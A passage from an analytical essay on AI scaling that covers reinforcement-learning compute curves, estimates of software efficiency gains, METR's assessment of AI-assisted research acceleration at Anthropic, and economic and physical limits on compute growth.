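Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the shape of the curve directly, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They kept 1,000 math problems out of training and regularly had the model attempt each one 16 times. They then fitted its average success rate, R, with an S-curve:

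R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

The largest run using ScaleRL, a combination of reinforcement learning methods, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out.

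With the fitted steepness of 1.7, the S-curve goes from 2% to 98% of its total gain over two orders of magnitude of compute. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's chart, where scores rose over four orders of magnitude. A likely explanation is that the ceiling depends on the model and method, and that OpenAI improved both between o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that did better early on had lower ceilings, so a short test could favor the wrong method.

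These results are weak evidence about much larger runs. At full rated speed, the chips used would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100,000 GPU-hours, a five-hundredth of the training run for GPT-6 Astra. The forecast also covered only a doubling of compute. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that such a fit predicts the end of a run from its beginning, which is much less than pre-training laws predict.

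Cheng and colleagues found that even doubling the length of training may not settle whether an S-curve or a straight line against the logarithm of compute is right. Both curves fit two reinforcement learning runs very well. When the runs were extended to nearly twice their length, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also used coding problems bent toward a plateau, as the S-curve predicted.

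### How pre-training changes the returns

A model's pre-training affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small language models that learned chess from human games and then practiced on puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the success rate by a roughly fixed amount, which was larger for models trained on more games. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers 54 training runs on math problems, also reports that larger models generally made better use of the compute.

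Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given compute budget between the two kinds of training. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. This is evidence against the fixed exchange rate that Ord's factor of a million assumes.

The gains also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. The formula for repeated attempts shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises p from 10% to 60% on most problems but lowers it from 1% to zero on a few. The trained model does much better on first attempts but can never solve those few problems, while the original model would solve nearly all of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

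The effect can reverse when a model rarely succeeds at first. On the BoxNet puzzle task, training on math raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. A developer therefore can't simply add the gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts, because training changes how much the extra attempts help.

### Paying once or paying for every use

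A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement by spending another $1 billion on training or by tripling the reasoning in each answer, which raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 3 cents. The extra training is cheaper only if the model gives more than 50 billion answers.

Ord estimates that scaling reinforcement learning was at first the less expensive way to improve performance. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 gave about the same benefit as tripling the number of reasoning tokens, and may have added only about 9% to the cost of training. For a company with many users, tripling the cost of every answer would have been far more expensive.

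An advantage of inference compute is that a company can adjust it to each problem. It can use little compute on most questions and 1,000 times as much on one whose solution is worth the expense. It can't do this with training compute, which it has to pay for before it knows what people will ask.

Reinforcement learning compute and inference compute are not always easy to separate, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. In a typical ScaleRL run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated attempts and 16 updated the model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) therefore distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that a developer uses to train a better model. The developer spends the compute for the second kind only once.

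If each kind of compute has logarithmic returns and the gains add together, the total gain is a × ln(P) + b × ln(R) + c × ln(I), where P, R and I are the amounts spent on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. A fixed budget produces the largest gain when another dollar would add the same amount whichever kind of compute it was spent on. This means a/P = b/R = c/I, so spending should be in the ratio a:b:c. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion, Ord suggested 3:1:2 as an example, which would give reinforcement learning a sixth of the total.

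While reinforcement learning was well below its best share of the compute budget, developers could multiply the compute they spent on it many times over without raising the total much. Once it reaches that share, further growth requires the whole budget to grow. In February 2026, Ord expected room for roughly two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, and expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In November 2026, METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but it was too early to test Ord's forecast.

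## Counting better software as extra compute

Developers can also raise ability by improving their software, which here includes training methods, model designs and data. Researchers express an improvement as compute by measuring how much less compute is needed to reach the same ability. Suppose one developer needs 10^25 operations to reach a certain score, and two years later another reaches it with 10^23. Better software has cut the compute needed 100-fold, which counts as two orders of magnitude of extra compute, or one a year.

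### The estimate of six times a year

This comparison needs an old model and a new one with the same ability, and a record-setting model has no older equal. Ho and colleagues get around this with the formula they fitted to model families:

ability = k × ln(F) + b

In the logarithmic model, ability equals k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and k is the slope. If better software raises b by Δb, a developer can lower ln(F) by Δb / k and still reach the same ability. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

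They set k to 0.168, the average of the three Llama families, and worked out b for each model from its ability and compute. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is 5.9, so better software cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year, or by 0.77 orders of magnitude.

The table shows what happens when the slope comes from one family instead of the average.

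| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The rounded figures for Llama 3.1 would give about 28. A smaller slope k raises the answer in two ways. Extra compute explains less of the observed progress, so a larger rise in b is left for software to explain, and each unit of b converts into more compute. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no software progress, to 50.

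### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

An earlier study by Ho and other colleagues, published in 2024, estimated that better software had cut the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 per year. Later work suggests the total may be ten times too high because larger training runs also tended to use better methods. Correcting for this would lower the rate to a factor of about 2 per year.

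| What the estimate compares | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.5 |
| Ability of record-setting models, with the slope from all models pooled | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Ability of record-setting models, with the slope from model families | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Training compute of models with similar ability | 10 (2 to 400) |

The pre-training estimate leaves out gains from everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to reason, while the estimates based on ability include them.

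For the last row, Ho and colleagues sorted models into bands of ability 0.3 units wide and tracked the smallest training run in each band. This measures how quickly developers catch up with a level already reached. Catching up is easier than setting a record, because later developers know that the level is attainable and can train on the leading model's answers. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of software progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or over 200 million times.

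Ho and colleagues consider the direct comparisons less reliable than their main method because few models fall into each band. The two methods also serve different purposes. Estimating when a small company could afford to match today's best model requires the rate of catching up, while forecasting the best models requires the rate among record-setters, which is probably lower.

### Compute's share of recent progress

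Between March 2023 and February 2025, the best models that did not reason before answering gained 6 ECI points a year. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The long-run growth trend in training compute stayed near fivefold a year, so a speedup there is unlikely to explain the faster gains.

Fivefold yearly growth in compute is 0.7 orders of magnitude. Multiplying that by the ECI points gained per tenfold increase in compute gives compute's contribution. The rest of the 14 points can then be converted back into compute.

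| ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from compute | Share of the 14 points | The rest, as a yearly factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (Llama 3.1) | 5.6 | 40% | 11 |
| 9 (average of Ho and colleagues) | 6.3 | 45% | 7 |
| 12.6 (Llama 2) | 8.8 | 63% | 2.6 |

On the average slope, training compute and everything else contribute about equally. But by the same calculation, compute alone would have added 5.6 to 8.8 points a year in the earlier period, when the best models gained only 6 points a year. That leaves little or nothing for software, even though software certainly improved in those years.

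A likely explanation is that the record-setting models did not follow the fivefold trend. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's training compute only about doubled each year. At that pace and the average slope, compute would have added 2.6 points a year, under half of the earlier trend and about a fifth of the later one. GPT-6 Astra then used ten times as much compute as GPT-5, so compute's share of progress also depends on the years chosen. A fair estimate is that compute accounts for a fifth to three fifths of recent progress.

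Some of the remainder comes from inference compute rather than better software, because reasoning models use much more compute per answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the trends on three of four capability measures became two to three times as steep when reasoning models arrived. Developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The three measures also rely heavily on math and programming, where a program can check answers automatically. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

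### Gains that appear only at scale

Adding software gains to compute gains assumes that the two are independent. This holds if a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but a method can also make the loss curve steeper. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−0.10 with an old method and as C^−0.15 with a new one. The factor saved then grows as the cube root of C, the old method's compute. A method that saves a factor of 2 in a small run would save a factor of 20 in a run 1,000 times larger.

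Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so some of them overlap.

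They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both are larger in bigger training runs.

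The result also shows that some apparent software progress can come from the choice of baseline. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. If training runs grew every year and nobody invented anything, software would still appear to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, but would show no improvement when measured against the transformer.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. If those figures are roughly right, a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured rate of software progress, and small developers have gained much less from new methods than the headline figure suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that savings were the same at every scale because they had too little data to test whether they varied.

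Software progress can depend on compute in another way, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. This makes it hard to tell how much of a speedup in software progress comes from better researchers, human or AI, and how much from larger experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That problem affects the most detailed study of software progress inside a developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team also interviewed about fifteen employees.

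METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

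Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

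If training compute grew no faster, software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose compute supplied 45% of Anthropic's earlier progress, as in the middle row of the table above, and kept contributing at the same rate. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress, which made up the other 55%, would have had to become 2.6 times as fast.

Readers cannot check much of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published estimate also depends partly on models that outsiders could not test. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

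Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labor and experiment compute makes it twice as fast. When the two grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44%, and Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. The exponents are assumptions, but the objection holds for any equation in which researchers need compute to test ideas. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve the objection,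 because experiments use a separate share of the company's compute.

In a November 2026 comment on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist proposed a simpler cause than AI assistants for Anthropic's speedup. It may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had earlier. The ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants with that change. Anthropic's trend also became roughly twice as steep, but not until late 2025.

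This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The delay would still need explaining, since Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A single switch to a new kind of training would raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI that keeps improving research should keep raising it. About a year of scores is too little to distinguish the two. The evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

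### Forethought's twelve further orders of magnitude

Forecasts to physical limits also need an estimate of how much software could still improve. Forethought arrives at about 12 orders of magnitude by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning.
2. GPT-4's training run was about 5,000 times as large as GPT-2's. Another increase of that size would put GPT-6 at 10^29 operations.
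3. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would have used 100,000 times as much compute as a person. Software could therefore improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.
4. The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they could learn from better material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders for this, which makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

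The second step is already out of date. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 10^27 operations, so the gap to the brain is now 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Changing only that step lowers the total to between 7 and 13, with a midpoint of 10.

The figure for the brain is uncertain too. A total of 10^24 operations is about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, and estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The total also leaves out evolution, which produced much of the brain's structure before any learning began. An AI model starts from random numbers, so a fair comparison might count some of evolution's work as part of the brain's compute.

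The comparison of operations is even weaker, because software efficiency is defined at equal ability, and GPT-6 Astra is far better than most people at some work and worse at other work. Its efficiency relative to a person therefore depends on the task. No measurements support the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, which make up most of the estimate. Forethought also suggests that the total could be higher, because it leaves out software gains other than training efficiency.

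### Lu's argument for repeated efficiency doublings

Lu bases the case for regular gains in efficiency on a distinction between the work a model requires, which Lu calls logical compute, and the energy needed to carry it out:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Scaling laws relate loss to logical compute but do not specify how that compute will be supplied. As the loss nears its floor, the logical compute needed rises steeply, and the energy needed rises steeply too unless efficiency improves. Efficiency here covers chips, number precision, model design and the running of large clusters.

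Lu then considers a developer with a constant yearly budget of energy. If efficiency doubles d times a year, the total logical compute after t years, relative to the starting amount, is

1 + (2^(d × t) − 1) / (d × ln 2)

With no gains in efficiency, ten years of constant spending would multiply the total by 11. If efficiency doubled every two years, about the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, the total would grow 90-fold. If it doubled every 16 months, the rate an earlier study found for image-recognition software, the total would grow almost 350-fold. With Lu's scaling exponent of 0.063, these increases would cut the reducible loss by 14%, 25% and 31%. With the exponent of 0.178 from the re-fitted loss curve, the first two cuts would be 35% and 55%.

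The argument is sound for a fixed budget, but growing budgets have paid for much of the increase in compute since 2020 and can continue to do so while investors are willing. Repeated doublings are strictly required only when spending and energy stop growing. Lu also acknowledges that AI has no agreed doubling rate comparable to Moore's law. The 16-month figure is one of two rates the paper works out. The other is about four doublings a year, based on a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of a given level of performance, but it measures the cost of using a model, not training one.

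### Counting each gain once

Lu warns against redefining compute whenever engineers find a more efficient way to do the same work, because forecasters can then count the same improvement twice. The clearest example is a switch to lower numerical precision, which a forecaster can count as better hardware or better software, but not both.

How to count software also depends on where the slope comes from. A slope fitted to one model family measures the effect of compute alone, so the forecaster should add software separately. The steeper slope that Ho and colleagues get from pooling all models already includes some software progress, so it should be used with their lower rate of 2.7 times a year. A trend over time, such as 14 ECI points a year, already includes compute, software and longer reasoning, so the forecaster should add nothing to it.

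Reasoning models create a similar overlap. The sixfold yearly gain includes the benefits of reinforcement learning and longer answers, since Ho and colleagues counted only training compute. Anyone who adds a separate gain for inference compute should first subtract its contribution from the software rate. Gains that grow with scale can also be counted twice, because a factor measured in today's largest runs may already depend on compute that the forecast counts elsewhere.

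Counts that are added together should also start from the same training run. The count of 17 orders of magnitude for a year of sunlight starts at 10^27 operations, while Forethought's 12 orders for software start from a model trained with 10^29. Adding them gives 29 but counts the two orders between those runs twice. If both counts start from GPT-6 Astra, the sum is 27.

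## Converting orders of magnitude into years

How long an order of magnitude takes depends on how compute grows. Suppose ability follows the logarithmic formula, y = a + b × log10(C), and compute starts at C0 and multiplies by g every year. After t years,

y = a + b × log10(C0) + b × log10(g) × t

If compute grows by a factor of g every year, each order of magnitude takes 1 / log10(g) years, however many came before it. If ability rises by b with each order of magnitude, it rises by b × log10(g) every year.

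Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that pace, compute grows by an order of magnitude every 1.4 years, and the 17 orders that a year of sunlight on Earth would allow would take about 24 years. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, 17 orders would take about 43 years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

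Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only while developers use a growing share of the world's chips for each run, or use them for longer or at lower precision. The chips sold through 2025 could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in a nine-month run at one-third utilization, 300 times the total for GPT-6 Astra. If one developer could eventually devote a tenth of the world's chips to a single run, runs could grow 30-fold relative to the chip supply. With runs growing fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, they would reach that limit in about five years. After that, runs would grow only as fast as the chip supply, and the 17 orders of magnitude would take about 39 years in all.

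### Linear growth

Now suppose compute rises by a fixed amount, r, each year:

y = a + b × log10(C0 + r × t)

Once r × t is much larger than C0, ability rises with the logarithm of time. Going from 10 to 100 years then adds as much ability as going from 100 to 1,000, so each order of magnitude takes ten times as long as the last.

With fivefold yearly growth, compute is currently increasing at a rate of ln(5) × C0, or 1.61 × C0 a year. If that absolute rate froze today, the next order of magnitude would require another 9 × C0 and take 5.6 years. The one after would require 90 × C0 and take 56 years. (Freezing growth at the amount gained over the past year, 0.8 × C0, would double both figures.)

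| How compute grows | Next order of magnitude | The one after | All 17 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 24 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 43 years |
| 1.49-fold a year | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | 98 years |
| By a fixed amount, 1.61 × C0 a year | 5.6 years | 56 years | 6 × 10^16 years |

The last entry is over four million times the age of the universe. For the 27 orders of magnitude that the Sun's whole output would allow, the first two rows become 39 and 68 years.

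If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially, progress in ability would slow long before compute neared a physical limit. On the average Llama slope, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 2.6 orders of magnitude more compute. Training compute alone would supply that in just under four years if it grew fivefold each year, but in about 270 years if it grew by a fixed amount.

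### Factories, constant output and worn-out chips

The kind of growth the world gets depends on how it makes chips and how long they last. Let C be the combined speed of all working AI chips. If training runs have a fixed length and use a fixed share of the chips, their size is proportional to C.

- Exponential growth: dC/dt = k × C. The chips in use pay for, or help build, the factories and power plants for more chips, so output rises with the stock.
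- Linear growth: dC/dt = r. Factories produce the same amount of computing power every year, and the chips never wear out.
- No growth: dC/dt = r − C/L. Factories produce the same amount every year, but chips last only L years on average. The stock levels off at r × L, when new chips merely replace old ones.

Recent sales show how much these cases differ. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year were around 13.5 million. The next table shows how many times larger the stock would become under three assumptions about later sales. The six-year life in the last column is only an example.

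| Years after 2025 | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay at the 2025 level | Same sales, chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 109 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10,600 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 100 million | 14 | 4.0 |

Chip retirement hardly affects the stock of AI chips today. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves it out of its estimates because most of the stock is new and chips last several years, though people disagree about how many. Retirement becomes decisive only when sales stop growing.

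A fixed budget would still buy exponentially more compute for a while, because chips improve. Epoch AI reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, and the third row of the earlier table uses this rate. But conventional chips can become only about seven orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit. Any later growth would require more energy, and therefore more power plants or solar panels.

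A fixed stock of chips keeps performing operations, so the total compute used by a training run that never ended would grow linearly with time. However, developers have a good reason to end runs.

### What could slow growth this decade

A long run commits a developer to the chips and methods available when it starts. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that better chips and software together raise effective compute at a continuous rate of q a year. A run of T years must start T years before the deadline, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−q × T). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to

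T × e^(−q × T)

This is largest when T = 1/q. Epoch AI assumes that software improves threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so q is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. Faster progress shortens the best length. If software improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would be under six months.

Training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to roughly threefold a year, unless developers added chips faster. GPT-6 Astra may still have been well short of the limit. Its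 run was estimated earlier, from its chip count, at 70 to 140 days, and a run of that length could become two to four times as long before reaching the limit.

Money is a tighter constraint. The cost of leading training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, which together with 1.49-fold better chips accounts for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Over 24 years at these rates, better chips would supply about 4 of the 17 orders of magnitude and higher spending the other 13. If the leading run costs $1 billion today, within ten years the leading run would cost more than the world economy now produces in a year. The 24-year figure is therefore not a usable forecast unless AI itself makes the economy grow enormously faster.

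Leading developers have a few years before they reach this constraint, because they can still increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would grow from 20% to 80% in about five years. After that, fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion, which is already almost 1% of world output.

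The companies paying for most of this construction are running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In November, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, construction delays and returns on AI spending. It also reported that UBS analysts thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

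Power has to grow with the number of chips. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the power use of all AI computing also tripled each year, starting from about 20 gigawatts, it would exceed today's world electricity supply within five years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

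Construction time links the money to the power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps of about ten times and wait to see the returns before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
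| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. The article estimates that this would delay the first trillion-dollar collection of AI chips from about 2030 to about 2035. If each order of magnitude kept taking a year longer than the last, all the way to the physical limits, 17 orders would take about 160 years. Growth would then be between exponential and linear.

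The argument depends on investors waiting for results and builders being unable to speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and the article allows for an added delay as short as four months for each tenfold increase. So far spending has grown faster than the article's baseline, in which OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

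### A forecast that ties software to compute

A slowdown in compute might also slow software, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker build a forecast on this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better software multiplies that compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, which economists use for the growth of ideas, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

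The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is what limits research, so extra labor, human or AI, does not speed it up. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. They state that it rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more compute.

If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of software soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total,

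growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the scaling exponent that relates the horizon to training compute when software stays the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The case for a constant γ is partly historical. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate, up to 2025. Within the model, that can happen only if F is a power law. But any other input that grew exponentially over those years would fit the horizons just as well, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 1.6-fold a year.

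Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested the power law on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark.

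That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models fell below the line. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for Meta's fixed amount of training text by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same predicted loss, which raised the figure to 94.9%. The fitted γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' average slope, converted with their formula for horizons, gives a factor of 4.2.

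Two model families are too few to settle the question, as the paper acknowledges. Qwen 2.5 is also a doubtful choice. Ho and colleagues excluded it from their main estimate because of distillation, though Whitfill and colleagues describe its effect as minimal.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, reported by the news site *The Information*, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows.

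Models would complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The results depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 97.2%, and the delay for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. With a separate estimate of how much labor matters at OpenAI, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation is based on OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI workers could multiply much faster.

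### Whether AI researchers could replace compute

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents can do research, research labor could keep growing quickly even if growth in the chip supply slowed. Whether that would speed up software progress depends on how easily labor can substitute for experiments.

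Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labor can replace compute in research. When σ is close to 0, research needs labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are. When σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for scarce compute.

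The first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' data, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gave contradictory answers. In its basic model, labor and compute are strong substitutes. A second version accounts for experiments at the scale of the leading AI models needing more compute as those models grow, and with it, the estimate of σ is close to 0. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to choose between the two. The answer probably depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the large-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues found suggest that researchers can miss some of the most valuable improvements if they rely on small ones.

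*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that progress could be limited not only by experiments but also by training compute, good data, the inference compute that AI researchers run on, or human labor for tasks AI cannot yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on those human tasks. It models research as requiring many kinds of task that cannot easily replace one another. While people still have to do some of the work, making AI workers cheaper helps less and less, and only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. The model omits experimental compute, so even full automation in it would not answer the objection about experiments.

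### Progress since the forecast

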